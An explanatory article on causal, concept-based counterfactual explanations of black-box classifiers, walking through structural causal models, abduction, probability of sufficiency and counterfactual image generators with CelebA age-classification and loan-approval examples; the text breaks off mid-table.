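# Explaining a single prediction by asking what a black-box model would have said had a concept been different

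## What does it mean to ask what a model would have said if a concept had been different?

Machine-learning models sort photographs, score loan applications and make other decisions through calculations too long for a person to follow. One way to explain a single decision is to work out what it would have been if a nameable fact about the case, such as a person's age or hair color, had been different. These facts are related, since an older person is more likely to have gray hair. The causal method of explanation therefore uses the machine-learning model together with a second model that describes how the facts affect one another.

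*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a neural network that classifies people in photographs as young or old. The network was trained on CelebA, which contains more than 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled for 40 yes-or-no attributes. It correctly classified one woman as young. To find out whether it would have classified her as old had she been old, the researchers generated four older versions of her photograph, with and without gray hair and with and without glasses. The network classified the version with neither as young and the other three as old. The causal model gave a 12.1 percent probability that this woman, if old, would have had gray hair, glasses or both, so the probability that the network would have classified her as old was also 12.1 percent. For two other people, a man and a woman, the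 same calculation gave a probability of 1. The first woman's low probability may mean that the network fails to detect signs of age in the face itself, but it could also result from a generated picture that did not age her enough.

### Black boxes and concepts

The network in this example is a black-box model, meaning that an investigator can run it on any input but the explanation does not use its internal workings. It is a function h that takes an input x, here the pixels of a photograph, and returns a prediction ŷ. Bjøru and colleagues assume nothing about the architecture or accuracy of h. Because the network can be wrong, whether the woman is young is a separate question from whether the network outputs "young". The method changes the fact about the woman and then checks the network's output.

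A local explanation explains one prediction, while a global explanation describes how a model behaves across many inputs. Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, give examples of both from a loan-approval algorithm. In the local example, the algorithm refused an applicant named Maeve, but would have approved her with a probability of 28 percent had the purpose of her loan been furniture. In the global example, a higher age is less likely to overturn a refusal across applicants than a better credit history.

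Concepts, usually written z, are properties of the input that a person can name, such as age, credit history or gray hair. In a table of loan applications, the columns are often concepts already. In a photograph, no single pixel represents gray hair, so changing that concept means changing many pixels together. A photograph also contains things that no list of concepts covers, such as the background. These make up the residual, w, and a generator has to combine z and w into a new picture before the network can classify it.

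A common alternative for images marks the pixels that most influenced the prediction, without using concepts. Bjøru and colleagues ran one such method, Grad-CAM, on the same photographs. It highlighted the man's chin and the area around the eyes of the woman beside him. The map shows which areas mattered, but a reader has to guess what it was about the chin that mattered and cannot tell what sort of change would have altered the prediction. The concept-based explanation showed that gray hair would have been enough for the network to classify the man as old, but glasses would not. (The researchers caution that the gray-haired pictures were of poorer quality, which may have contributed to this result.) Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, had earlier asked the same sort of question about a network that predicts gender. The network classified a beardless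 woman's face as a woman's, and they asked how the prediction would have changed if she had had a beard.

An explanation that names concepts can still be wrong, because concepts tend to occur together. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, imagine a set of street photographs in which cars and bicycles usually appear together. A network could learn to recognise bicycles without using the cars, and an explanation based on correlations could still name cars as the reason. They reproduced the problem by training a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using pictures of a single bar in which 90 percent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 percent of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour. Testing this by recolouring a bar and leaving everything else the same gave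 the right answer, since the prediction did not change. But TCAV, a method that scores concepts by finding directions for them in a network's internal activity, wrongly gave colour the highest possible score, 1.0.

### Observation, intervention and the structural counterfactual

Recolouring a bar is easy because nothing else depends on its colour. Age is harder, and the method handles it with a structural causal model, or SCM. An SCM is a set of variables, each with an equation that fixes its value from its direct causes and a noise term, together with a probability distribution over the noise. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a machine-learning textbook, compare it to a computer program that first draws some random numbers and then computes every variable from them in turn. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image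 Classifiers*, use a very small example for faces, in which age affects hair colour:

Gray Hair = f(Young, u)

The noise term u stands for everything besides age that decides whether this person's hair is gray. Bjøru and colleagues specify such an equation in full. Theirs also includes gender, and for women it reduces to three possibilities, one for each kind of person the noise can pick out:

| Kind of person | Hair if young | Hair if old | Share of women |
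|---|---|---|---|
| Never gray | Not gray | Not gray | 92.5% |
| Gray with age | Not gray | Gray | 7.4% |
| Always gray | Gray | Gray | 0.1% |

The shares fit a collection of celebrity photographs, where gray hair is rare, and would need adjusting for the population at large.

This small model shows how observing a fact differs from bringing it about. Suppose half the women are old. If we observe that a woman has gray hair, the probability that she is old is about 99 percent. If a hairdresser instead dyes every woman's hair gray, half of them are still old, and gray hair is no longer evidence of age. The dyeing is an intervention, written do(Gray Hair = 1). It sets a concept to a value and removes the concept's dependence on its own causes, but leaves every other equation unchanged. The intervention do(Young = 0), which makes every woman old, therefore does change hair colour, because gray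 hair is a descendant of age, or a concept that age affects. Under this intervention, 7.5 percent of the women would have gray hair.

That 7.5 percent describes women in general, whereas a structural counterfactual describes what would have happened to one person under the intervention, with her own noise term unchanged. If a young woman's photograph shows gray hair, only the "always gray" row of the table fits her, so she would certainly have had gray hair if old. For a young woman without gray hair, that row is ruled out, and the probability that she would have had gray hair if old is 7.4 percent. The equation and the intervention are the same for both women, but their photographs give different evidence about their noise terms.

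Evidence can also come from an outcome. In an example from Hardt and Recht, a driver chooses between two routes by tossing a coin. Half of all days are bad traffic days, when both routes are jammed. Each route also has an accident half the time, independently of the other. If an intervention sends the driver down route 0, traffic is good with probability 1/4, since the day must be good and the route free of accidents. Suppose instead that the driver took route 1 this morning and got stuck. The jam raises the probability of a bad traffic day from 1/2 to 2/3, so the chance that route 0 would have been clear this morning falls to 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6.

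The opening case has the same structure. The quantity that Bjøru and colleagues calculate is

P(ŷ = old under do(Young = 0), given x and ŷ = young)

or, in words, the probability that the network would have returned "old" had this person been old, given her actual photograph and the actual prediction. This came to 0.121. They also calculated an interventional version, which draws hair colour and glasses afresh and disregards what the photograph shows of them, and got 0.137. For this woman the two are close, but they answer different questions.

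Judea Pearl, whose theory of causation underlies all this work, treats observation, intervention and counterfactuals as three rungs of a ladder. Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, illustrate the rungs with a heated flat. On the first rung, one asks how likely the flat is to be warm if the heating is seen to be on; on the second, whether it will get warm if someone turns the heating on; and on the third, how comfortable it would have been had the heating stayed off. Information about a lower rung does not, in general, answer a question on a higher one. In a loan example from Galhotra and colleagues, data and a causal graph can be enough to estimate how many applicants would get a loan if all of them chose to repay over 24 months. But the do-operator alone cannot express the counterfactual question of how many applicants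 already refused would have got a loan on those terms.

Image generators also illustrate the difference between an intervention and a counterfactual. As Dash and colleagues describe, a generator that handles interventions can produce women with moustaches, a combination missing from its training photographs, but these are new women. A counterfactual image has to show the same face as the original and keep everything unrelated to the change as it was.

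### Two meanings of "counterfactual explanation"

In machine learning the phrase "counterfactual explanation" often refers to something with no causal model behind it. That usage goes back to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, who wanted to give people a usable account of automated decisions about them. Their standard example is an applicant who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. To find such statements they choose a desired output y′ and search for an altered input x′ that makes the following sum small:

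λ · (h(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The left-hand term measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and d measures how far the altered input is from the original. The search raises the weight λ until the output is close enough to y′. The suggested d adds up the changes in all the features, each divided by that feature's typical spread, which tends to produce counterfactuals that alter only a few features. The result is a nearest-input counterfactual, the smallest change to an input that changes the prediction.

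Wachter and colleagues tried this on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. For one Black student with an LSAT score of 28, the search found that the network would have predicted an average grade if the student had been white and scored 33.5. The search deliberately treats race, grades and exam score as if none affected the others. Wachter and colleagues argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and hard to explain to the public, and that a person who only wants to check a file for errors may not need one. They accept that a causal model could help experts, such as doctors deciding which treatment would take a patient out of danger.

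The nearest-input search starts from a different output and looks for the smallest change to the input that would produce it, whereas a structural counterfactual starts from a change to a named concept, works out the consequences for that concept's descendants, and then runs the black box on the result. Wachter and colleagues note that if the nearest change includes a person's race, the decision depended on race. If the nearest change leaves race alone, the decision may still have depended on it, because some other change may have been smaller. A structural counterfactual can test the effect of race directly, but it needs a causal model that someone has to defend. Galhotra and colleagues also object that the smallest change found by a nearest-input search may not correspond to anything a person could do, because real attributes depend on one another.

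Age classification illustrates the difference. *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning* (2019) describes a search, on the same CelebA photographs, for edits that shift a young-or-old classifier's prediction toward old. The search had to exclude the age attribute, because otherwise it would probably have just edited the person's age. Bjøru and colleagues instead ask what would happen if the person's age were changed, and they treat gray hair and glasses as possible consequences of that change.

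### Where the method comes from

Pearl's recipe for a structural counterfactual has three steps: abduction, which infers the noise from what was observed; action, which makes the intervention; and prediction, which computes the result. Researchers began applying these ideas to image classifiers in 2019. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, altered characteristics of generated faces to test a smile detector, but did not model how one characteristic affects another. Goyal and colleagues intervened on concepts and averaged the effect over many images, so their measure describes a classifier's general behaviour and does not explain any one prediction. Parafita and Vitrià started from a single face and a causal graph, but Bjøru and colleagues point out that this system estimates average effects and does not allow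 exact counterfactual inference. Later systems followed Pearl's recipe more closely. Pawlowski and colleagues published DeepSCM, a method for counterfactual images, in 2020, and Dash and colleagues developed a rival method for faces in work published between 2020 and 2022. Galhotra and colleagues built LEWIS, the system behind the loan examples, for tables in 2021. Bjøru and colleagues published a more general framework in December 2025. It treats the black box, the generator and the causal model as separate parts, and it can return a range of probabilities instead of a single number when the causal model is not fully known.

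## How is the answer calculated for a single prediction?

The calculation runs through the causal model over the concepts, written M, then the generator α, and finally the black box h. It starts from the noise terms u and ends with the prediction ŷ:

u → z, then (z, w) → x, then x → ŷ

Bjøru and colleagues treat the whole chain as one causal model, in which α and h are two further equations without noise terms. Age is therefore a cause of the network's prediction, but only through the picture. The thesis *Causal Post-hoc Explainable AI* calls this kind of explanation externally causal, because it measures the indirect effect of real-world concepts on a model's output. An internally causal explanation measures the direct effect of the model's own input features, such as pixels.

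The age in M is the person's actual age, not the age the network predicts. Bjøru and colleagues illustrate the difference with a classifier that returns the same output for every picture. Changing a person's age in M then changes the picture but not the output, so the calculated effect of age on the output is zero.

The chain works only if the noise terms are independent of one another, so that no hidden factor affects two concepts at once. The generator must also be reversible, so that an investigator can split a photograph into its concept values and its residual. Finally, the residual must be independent of the concepts, because the calculation changes the concepts z while keeping the residual w fixed. If gray hair were missing from the list of concepts, it would belong to the residual, and the older version of a young woman would keep her present hair, however likely she was to go gray.

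### A loan application with additive noise

The arithmetic is simplest when the noise is a number that the equation adds on. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example with two concepts, salary and bank balance. It needs no generator, because the black box takes the concepts themselves as its inputs. The black box approves a loan if

salary + 5 × balance

reaches $225,000. One applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, which comes to $200,000, so the black box refuses the loan. The causal model contains the equation

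balance = 0.3 × salary + u

in which people save 30 percent of their salary, and u covers everything else that affects their balance. Would the black box have approved the loan if this applicant had earned $85,000?

Abduction solves the equation for the noise. A salary of $75,000 accounts for $22,500 of the $25,000 balance, so u is $2,500. The action step replaces whatever determined the salary with the fixed value $85,000 and leaves the equation for the balance unchanged. Prediction then uses the same u to compute the new balance, which is 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500, or $28,000. The black box now computes 85,000 + 5 × 28,000, or exactly $225,000, and approves the loan. If the balance had stayed at $25,000, the total would have been only $210,000, and the higher salary would not have been enough for approval.

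The answer is specific to this applicant. Another person with the same salary but only $20,000 in the bank has a u of −$2,500. With a salary of $85,000, that person would have had $23,000 in the bank and a total of $200,000, so the black box would still have refused the application.

With additive noise, an investigator can skip the explicit calculation of u. If f is the part of an equation that depends on a concept's causes, then

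counterfactual value = observed value + f(new causes) − f(old causes)

Someone who earns $40,000 and has $15,000 saved has a u of $3,000. With an income of $50,000, this person would have saved 15,000 + 15,000 − 12,000, or $18,000. The $3,000 is part of both the observed and the counterfactual savings, so u doesn't have to be calculated separately. When there are more than two concepts, the calculation follows their causal order, so that each concept's value is based on the counterfactual values of its causes.

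Karimi and colleagues want to tell people how to get a better decision, rather than explain the one they got. They therefore repeat the three steps for many possible interventions and pick the smallest one that changes the output, measuring each change relative to that feature's range. In a test on German credit records, a classifier rated a 32-year-old man as a risky customer for a loan of $1,938 over 24 months. The smallest intervention was to apply a year later for $800 less. The smaller loan also shortened the repayment period to 22 months, because the causal model computes that period from the size of the loan. A search that treated the features as independent recommended waiting six years instead. For 50 applicants with unfavorable decisions, the changes recommended by the independent search were on average 39 percent larger than those from the causal search when the classifier was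 a logistic regression, and 65 percent larger when it was a decision tree. The same three steps can be used to advise people about future decisions and to explain past ones, as long as the equations do not change in the meantime.

An investigator must also choose what kind of change the action step represents. The usual do-operator cuts a concept off from its causes. If it sets the first applicant's balance to $30,000, the balance stays at $30,000 whatever happens to the salary. Karimi and colleagues point out that someone who borrows $5,000 from family would probably go on saving as before. An additive intervention represents this by adding $5,000 to the balance and keeping the equation that links it to salary. If the applicant's salary also rose to $85,000, the balance would then be $33,000. Bjøru and colleagues use only interventions that cut a concept off from its causes.

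### Gray hair and noise that selects a function

In the loan example, an observed balance is compatible with only one value of the noise, u. Hardt and Recht explain that a counterfactual is a single number when the evidence leaves only one possible value for the noise. Otherwise, it has a probability distribution. Karimi and colleagues note that the noise does not have to be additive for the answer to be unique, as long as the equations can be solved for the noise.

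This does not work for a yes-or-no concept like gray hair. If a man has no gray hair, no subtraction can show how close he was to having it. Bjøru and colleagues therefore have each value of the noise term correspond to a complete rule for when a person has gray hair. In their causal model, gray hair depends on gender and age, each with two values, which gives four combinations. A rule assigns "gray" or "not gray" to each combination, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules.

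They gave 11 of the rules a probability of zero, including every rule under which someone has gray hair when young but not when old. These are the other five, which for women reduce to the three possibilities in the previous section:

| Gray hair if a man | Gray hair if a woman | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 0.774 |
| Only when old | Never | 0.151 |
| Only when old | Only when old | 0.071 |
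| Always | Only when old | 0.003 |
| Always | Always | 0.001 |

Once the researchers choose these five rules, the data determine the probabilities. A young woman can have gray hair only under the last rule, so that rule's probability must equal the share of young women with gray hair, 0.1 percent. Young men can have gray hair under the last two rules, and 0.4 percent of them do, which leaves 0.3 percent for the rule in the fourth row. The shares of old women and old men with gray hair, 7.5 and 22.6 percent, determine the remaining probabilities in the same way. The five rules are an assumption, and other sets of rules can fit the same data.

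For a photograph of a young man with gray hair, abduction removes every rule that conflicts with the photograph, leaving the two under which men always have gray hair. Their probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001 are rescaled to add up to 1, becoming 3/4 and 1/4. The action step then sets his age to old. Both rules still give him gray hair, so the probability that he would have had gray hair if old is 1. A calculation that ignored his gray hair would use all five rules and give 0.226, the figure for men in general.

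The same steps give these results for other young people:

| Person in the photograph | Probability of that hair in a young person of that gender | Gray if old, using the observed hair | Gray if old, ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with gray hair | 0.004 | 1 | 0.226 |
| Man without gray hair | 0.996 | 0.223 | 0.226 |
| Woman with gray hair | 0.001 | 1 | 0.075 |
| Woman without gray hair | 0.999 | 0.074 | 0.075 |

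Abduction matters a great deal for the people with gray hair and hardly at all for the others. This is because learning a fact can change the probability of anything else by at most the prior probability that the fact was false. The model predicts that a young woman will not have gray hair 99.9 percent of the time, so taking its absence into account can move the answer by no more than 0.001. Gray hair on a young man is so unusual that observing it could move the answer by almost 1. An investigator can therefore skip abduction for typical cases with little effect on the answer. But explanations are often most useful for unusual cases, where skipping abduction can change the answer a lot.

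### From concepts to the black box's output

The gray-hair calculation ends with a concept, and the explanation needs an output of h. For a given change, such as setting age to old, every concept belongs to one of three groups: those that the investigator changes, their descendants, and all the rest. The changed concepts take their new values and the rest keep their observed ones. Only the descendants are uncertain, so the formula adds up the possibilities for them:

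P(ŷ = target under do(change), given x and ŷ) = Σ over d of P(d) × I(d)

Here d is one possible combination of values for the descendants. P(d) is the probability of that combination under the intervention, given all the concept values observed in this case. I(d) is 1 if h returns the target output for the generated input α(change, d, rest, w), and 0 otherwise. The investigator therefore generates one input for each combination, runs the black box on all of them, and adds up the probabilities of the combinations whose inputs produce the target output.

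Abduction enters through P(d), which is itself a sum over the possible values of the noise:

P(d) = Σ over u of P(u) × fit(u) × result(u, d) / P(observed descendants)

The term fit(u) is 1 if the noise u reproduces the descendants' observed values and 0 otherwise. The term result(u, d) is 1 if the same noise produces d after the change. The divisor is the probability of the descendants' observed values, given the other observed concepts. Dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. For the young man with gray hair, the sum on top is 0.003 + 0.001 and the divisor is 0.004.

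The sum includes only the descendants' noise terms, because the intervention has cut the changed concepts off from their own noise and the remaining concepts keep values that the investigator already knows. The evidence about the noise comes from the concepts in the photograph. The original prediction ŷ adds no information, because h always returns the same output for the same photograph. In Hardt and Recht's traffic example, by contrast, the jam was the main evidence about the state of the roads that morning.

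A concept without descendants needs only one generated input, so the probability is either 0 or 1. Gray hair has no descendants in this model, so one gray-haired picture of the young man in the previous section was enough to give a probability of 1.

### The woman whom the network still classified as young

Changing age takes more work, because age affects both gray hair and glasses. The first woman in the previous section is young and wears makeup, and has no glasses or gray hair. The intervention do(Young = 0) makes her old but leaves her gender and makeup unchanged. She may or may not then have gray hair, and may or may not wear glasses, so the researchers generated four pictures, one for each combination.

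The gray-hair rules supply one part of the total of 0.121, since a young woman without gray hair would have it if old with a probability of 0.074. If hair and glasses do not affect each other, the total then implies a probability of about 0.051 that she would have worn glasses. Multiplying these figures gives the approximate weight of each picture:

| Picture of the woman as old | Approximate probability | Network's output |
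|---|---|---|
| No gray hair, no glasses | 0.879 | Young |
| Gray hair only | 0.070 | Old |
| Glasses only | 0.047 | Old |
| Gray hair and glasses | 0.004 | Old |

The last three probabilities add up to 0.121. The causal model supplies the probabilities and the black box supplies the outputs, so a low total can come from either. Here it depends heavily on how rare gray hair is among the celebrities in the data. If half of the young women without gray hair would have it when old, the same four pictures and outputs would give a total of about 0.53. A reader who sees only 0.121 could conclude that the network barely responds to signs of age, even though it responded to both visible signs that the researchers added.

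Treating the concepts as independent gives a probability of 0. Making the woman old then changes neither her hair nor her glasses, so only the first picture counts, and the network classified it as young. This calculation leaves out every effect that age has through another listed concept.

Bjøru and colleagues argue that this makes the independent calculation depend on the choice of vocabulary. If age is the only concept on the list, all of its influence on the picture counts as direct, but if the list also contains every physical feature that age affects, changing age alone has no effect. The total influence, which includes effects through other concepts, should be the same in both cases, but only if the generator adds the effects of age that the list leaves out, for instance by giving older faces gray hair as often as it really occurs.

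The interventional probability, which ignores the woman's observed hair and glasses, was 0.137. It differs from 0.121 almost entirely because of glasses, since the two figures for gray hair are 0.074 and 0.075. Working back from the total as before implies an interventional probability of about 0.067 for glasses, compared with 0.051 when the calculation takes into account that she wore none when young. Someone who wears glasses at every age would probably have been wearing them in the photograph, so their absence makes glasses in old age less likely too. When Bjøru and colleagues did not commit to one set of rules, any probability from 0.121 to 0.138 was consistent with the data.

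### Probability of sufficiency

Judea Pearl's name for the quantity in these examples is the probability of sufficiency. For a possible cause A and an outcome B, both of which are absent, it is the probability that bringing about A would have brought about B:

P(B = 1 under do(A = 1), given A = 0 and B = 0)

Bjøru and colleagues adapt the definition by letting A be a change to one or more concepts and B a change in the black box's output. The new concept value must differ from the observed one, and the target output must differ from the actual prediction, which limits the question to cases where a change is possible. If the network already classifies someone as old, for example, the probability that making the person old would have changed the output from young to old has no meaning.

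The number applies to the concept's new value and the model's new output, so it explains the original prediction only indirectly. Relating it to that prediction is simple when the concept is yes-or-no. The woman was young and the only alternative was old, so the probability that being old would have been sufficient for the output "old" is also the probability that being young was necessary for the output "young". For her, this probability was only 0.121.

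When a concept has more than two values, the two probabilities can differ. Suppose a lender's algorithm refuses an applicant who rents a home, and would have approved the same applicant as an owner but not as someone living with relatives. Owning a home would have been sufficient for approval, but renting was not necessary for the refusal, because the algorithm would also have refused the applicant if they lived with relatives. An explanation that mentions only owning is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that renting was the problem.

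The explanation reaches the reader as a sentence, in a form that Bjøru and colleagues adapt from Galhotra and colleagues' work on loans. It names the case and its concept values, the decision, the change, the alternative decision and the probability. For the woman in the photograph it would read roughly as follows:

> This photograph shows a young woman with makeup and no glasses or gray hair, and the network classified her as young. The network would have classified her as old with probability 0.121 if she had been old.

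A probability this low makes a weak explanation, because it means the change would probably not have worked. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that an investigator could set a minimum probability and present only the changes that reach it. The explanation could then leave the number out, which should make it easier to understand. With a minimum of 0.9, for example, a change of age would explain the predictions for the other two people, whose probability was 1, but not the prediction for this woman. But the reader could no longer tell a change that always works from one that fails one time in ten.

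### Choosing which change to present

So far the investigator has chosen the change in advance. To find the best explanation for a case, the investigator would have to compare many changes, including changes to several concepts at once. Bjøru and colleagues propose that a good explanation should have a high probability and intervene on few concepts. Only the concepts that the investigator sets are counted, so making someone old is one change, even if gray hair and glasses follow from it. In a nearest-input search, a picture that differed in all three respects would be three changes from the original.

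The two criteria can conflict. For the woman, changing age alone gives a probability of 0.121. Setting both age and gray hair raises it to 1, because the network classified her as old in both pictures that combine the two, one with glasses and one without. The longer explanation is certain, but the reader has to imagine two changes.

The number of candidates doubles with each additional yes-or-no concept. The model for the age classifier has five concepts (age, gender, makeup, glasses and gray hair), so there are 2⁵, or 32, ways to choose which of them to change, including changing none. This is manageable, especially because 32 pictures of a given face cover every combination of concept values and can be reused for all the interventions. With all 40 attributes in the CelebA labels, there would be more than a trillion combinations. Bjøru and colleagues suggest using existing methods that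 score the importance of concepts to decide which ones to change first, and ending the search early. They leave the search for the best explanation to future work.

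## How do changed concepts become an input the model can read?

When the woman in the photograph is changed to old, the causal model produces a short list of values, such as old, female, wearing makeup, gray-haired and without glasses. The age classifier accepts only pixels, so a generator has to turn the list into a photograph. For text, a language model can rewrite the original to match the changed values.

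Countless photographs fit the same list of values, and most of them show other people. The picture has to keep this woman's face, pose and background, which means that the investigator needs the residual w as well as the new concept values z′. Abduction therefore happens twice. The observed concepts are evidence about the concept noise, which determines z′, and the photograph is evidence about w:

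(z, w) = α⁻¹(x), then x′ = α(z′, w)

In CelebA, human labels already supply z, so only w is missing. Parafita and Vitrià discussed what such a causal generator would require as early as 2019. Later designs differ mainly in where they get w and how well they separate it from z.

### Why the residual must not depend on the concepts

Bjøru and colleagues use five of the 40 CelebA attributes to explain the age classifier and leave the other 35 in the residual, w. One of those 35 is a receding hairline, which Dash and colleagues treat as an effect of age. If w stays fixed, a young man keeps his hairline when the generator makes him old. He would also keep his hair color if gray hair were not among the five. If the generator has learned to move the hairline whenever it changes the age, the picture may be more realistic, but w has not really stayed fixed. Which of these happens depends on how the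 generator was trained, and the causal model does not indicate which it will be.

A generator may fail to separate the two properties even when both are listed. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, showed this with colored pictures of handwritten digits. In one set of training pictures the colors were random, and in another each digit had its own range of hues. They used the trained generators to change the digit and keep the color. On a scale where the full range of hues is 100 points, one generator got the color wrong by 1.5 points on average after training on random colors, but by 14.2 points after training on the matched ones, because it had learned digit and color as a single property.

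The error fell to 3.9 points when 1 percent of the digits in the matched set had random colors, and to 3.1 when the data was also resampled to make digit and color independent. Without the randomly colored digits, resampling left an error of 7.5 points because the data had no examples of the missing combinations. Photographs of faces have similar gaps. Only 0.1 percent of the young women in CelebA have gray hair, so a generator sees very few examples of that combination.

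Some researchers build the independence requirement into training. *Single-Cell Concept Bottleneck Generative Models for Interpretable and Controllable Cellular Editing* (Andersson, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) predicts what a particular cell's gene activity would have been under a different treatment. The training procedure penalizes any covariance between the concepts and the residual. This discourages linear relationships, but two quantities with zero covariance can still depend on each other nonlinearly.

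### Deep SCM and ImageCFGen

Pawlowski and colleagues' Deep SCM uses a variational autoencoder to generate the image. An encoder compresses the photograph into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and a decoder redraws the photograph from that vector and the concept values. Training rewards accurate redrawing and penalizes vectors that carry too much information. Because the decoder receives the concept values separately, the vector doesn't have to include them and can serve as most of the residual. The rest of the residual is the small pixel-level difference between the decoder's output and the photograph. To produce a counterfactual, the decoder redraws the photograph using the same residual and the new concept values.

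The penalty matters because a powerful decoder can learn to reconstruct images without using the concepts. If the latent vector already describes the whole face, including its age, the decoder can redraw the photograph perfectly without the age label, so changing the label doesn't change the image. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023), which uses a larger autoencoder with several layers of latent variables, describes this failure and notes that a heavier penalty can reduce it.

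Dash and colleagues' system, ImageCFGen, has a similar layout but a different way of training. It produces a counterfactual x_c from a photograph x with attributes a:

x_c = G(E(x, a), a_c)

The encoder E infers the latent vector, which is the residual. An SCM over the attributes a then makes the requested change and updates the descendants of whatever was changed, in causal order, to give a_c. The generator G generates an image from the original latent vector and a_c.

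Dash and colleagues trained the encoder E and the generator G against a third network, the discriminator, which receives an image together with a latent vector and the attributes. Either the image is a real photograph and the vector comes from the encoder, or the vector is random and the image comes from the generator. The discriminator learns to tell the two cases apart, while E and G learn to make them indistinguishable. This usually gives sharper pictures than an autoencoder, but it doesn't force the generator to reproduce a given photograph. So the researchers then froze the generator and trained the encoder further to reduce the reconstruction error. Together with a better generator design, this lowered the mean squared error between photographs and their reconstructions from 0.177 to 0.103.

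The remaining error affects how the explanation has to be computed. Suppose the generator smooths everybody's skin slightly. If an investigator compares the network's output on the original photograph with its output on the counterfactual, a difference could come from the changed attribute or from the smoother skin. Dash and colleagues therefore use the reconstruction as the starting point:

x_r = G(E(x, a), a)

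Both x_r and x_c come from the same generator and latent vector, so the smoothing affects both, and only the attributes differ. However, the comparison explains the network's output on the reconstruction, x_r. If the network classifies x_r differently from the original photograph, the explanation is for a prediction the network didn't make from the photograph.

Dash and colleagues also showed people pairs consisting of a reconstruction and a counterfactual and asked which picture had been edited. Across 66 responses, people got an average of 5.15 out of 10 pairs right, about the same as guessing. The edits apparently added few visible flaws, although the test can't detect flaws that both pictures share.

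On handwritten digits, neither system was clearly better. After a change in stroke thickness, the median error in thickness was 0.41 for ImageCFGen and 0.25 for Deep SCM, but after a change in brightness ImageCFGen had the smaller error, 10.7 against 12.5. On CelebA, Deep SCM changed hair and skin color only partially and failed to add bangs, while ImageCFGen did add them. But Deep SCM had not been applied to CelebA before, so Dash and colleagues had to build that version of their competitor themselves.

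### StarGAN and the whole photograph as residual

Bjøru and colleagues chose a simpler solution. Their generator, StarGAN, takes a photograph and a list of desired concept values and returns an edited photograph. It has no encoder to extract a residual, so the whole original photograph is used as the residual, and w = x.

This breaks the independence requirement, since a photograph of a young woman shows that she is young. Bjøru and colleagues instead rely on StarGAN to overwrite every trace of the old concept values. Its training encourages this by using classifiers to check whether the edited picture has the desired values, and by making a second edit, back to the original values, which should restore the original photograph. The researchers checked the results by looking at the pictures. They describe the generator as a proof of concept and leave better image quality to future work.

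How StarGAN changes a concept also depends on which other concepts are on the list. If age is the only one, the generator may well learn to add gray hair to older faces, which is what the calculation requires in that case. If gray hair is also on the list, the classifiers check the two separately, so training favors aging the face without changing the hair.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which can produce highly realistic images, provide another way to obtain a residual. Such a model learns to remove noise from a picture in many small steps. In its deterministic form, it can also run in reverse and turn a photograph into noise. In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) run the model in reverse with the person's actual concept values and treat the resulting noise as the residual. They then run it forward from that noise with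 the new values. If the values are unchanged and the model is perfect, this second run reproduces the original photograph.

The noise mainly records low-level structure, and a face can start to look like someone else's as the model refines it. Rasal and colleagues therefore add a second encoder, which summarizes the photograph's high-level features in a compact code that stays the same at every step of the forward run. They call this semantic abduction, whereas spatial abduction uses the noise alone.

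Diffusion models also tend to neglect the concept values. The usual remedy, called guidance, has the model predict the noise twice at each step, with and without the concepts, and exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without concepts + g × (prediction with concepts − prediction without concepts)

A weight g above 1 makes the requested change more visible, but it also makes the picture differ more from the original. Rasal and colleagues measured both effects on CelebA-HQ, a higher-quality selection of the celebrity photographs. They added or removed glasses and checked the result with a separate classifier. With spatial abduction, raising g to 3 improved the classifier's score from 94.1 to 99.3 out of 100, but it also increased the error in reproducing an unedited photograph from 0.034 to 0.196. With g at 2, semantic abduction kept the face much closer to the original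 than spatial abduction did, but its score for the glasses was slightly lower.

Guidance can introduce a causal error too. A single weight exaggerates all the concept values, including those that should stay the same. When the generator makes a woman with makeup older, for example, it may also give her heavier makeup. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, call this attribute amplification and note that it can happen even if the causal graph is correct. They divide the concepts into groups with separate weights, so that the exaggeration applies only to the changed concepts and their descendants.

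Rasal and colleagues also tried adjusting the guidance for each photograph at every step, which preserved backgrounds, hairstyles and skin tone better. It took about three minutes per image on a high-end consumer graphics card. At that rate, generating all 32 combinations of five yes-or-no concepts for one face would take more than an hour and a half.

Training a new diffusion model for every set of concepts also takes a lot of computation. In *Causal-Adapter* (2025), researchers at AstraZeneca, the University of Edinburgh and elsewhere left an existing text-to-image model unchanged and trained a smaller network that feeds the concept values into it. Text prompts alone were too imprecise to specify a quantity such as the volume of the ventricles in a brain scan. The researchers report up to 86 percent less error than earlier methods in reproducing unedited photographs from CelebA.

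### Measuring the quality of a counterfactual picture

Nobody has a photograph of the same woman as she would have looked on the same day had she been old, so there is nothing to compare a generated picture with. Monteiro and colleagues instead test three properties that counterfactuals have in every causal model. Write f(x, z, z′) for the picture that results when the concepts of photograph x change from z to z′:

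| Property | What should happen | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Changing nothing returns the original: f(x, z, z) = x | Distance between the two pictures |
| Effectiveness | The new picture has the concept values z′ | A classifier or formula that reads the concepts from the picture |
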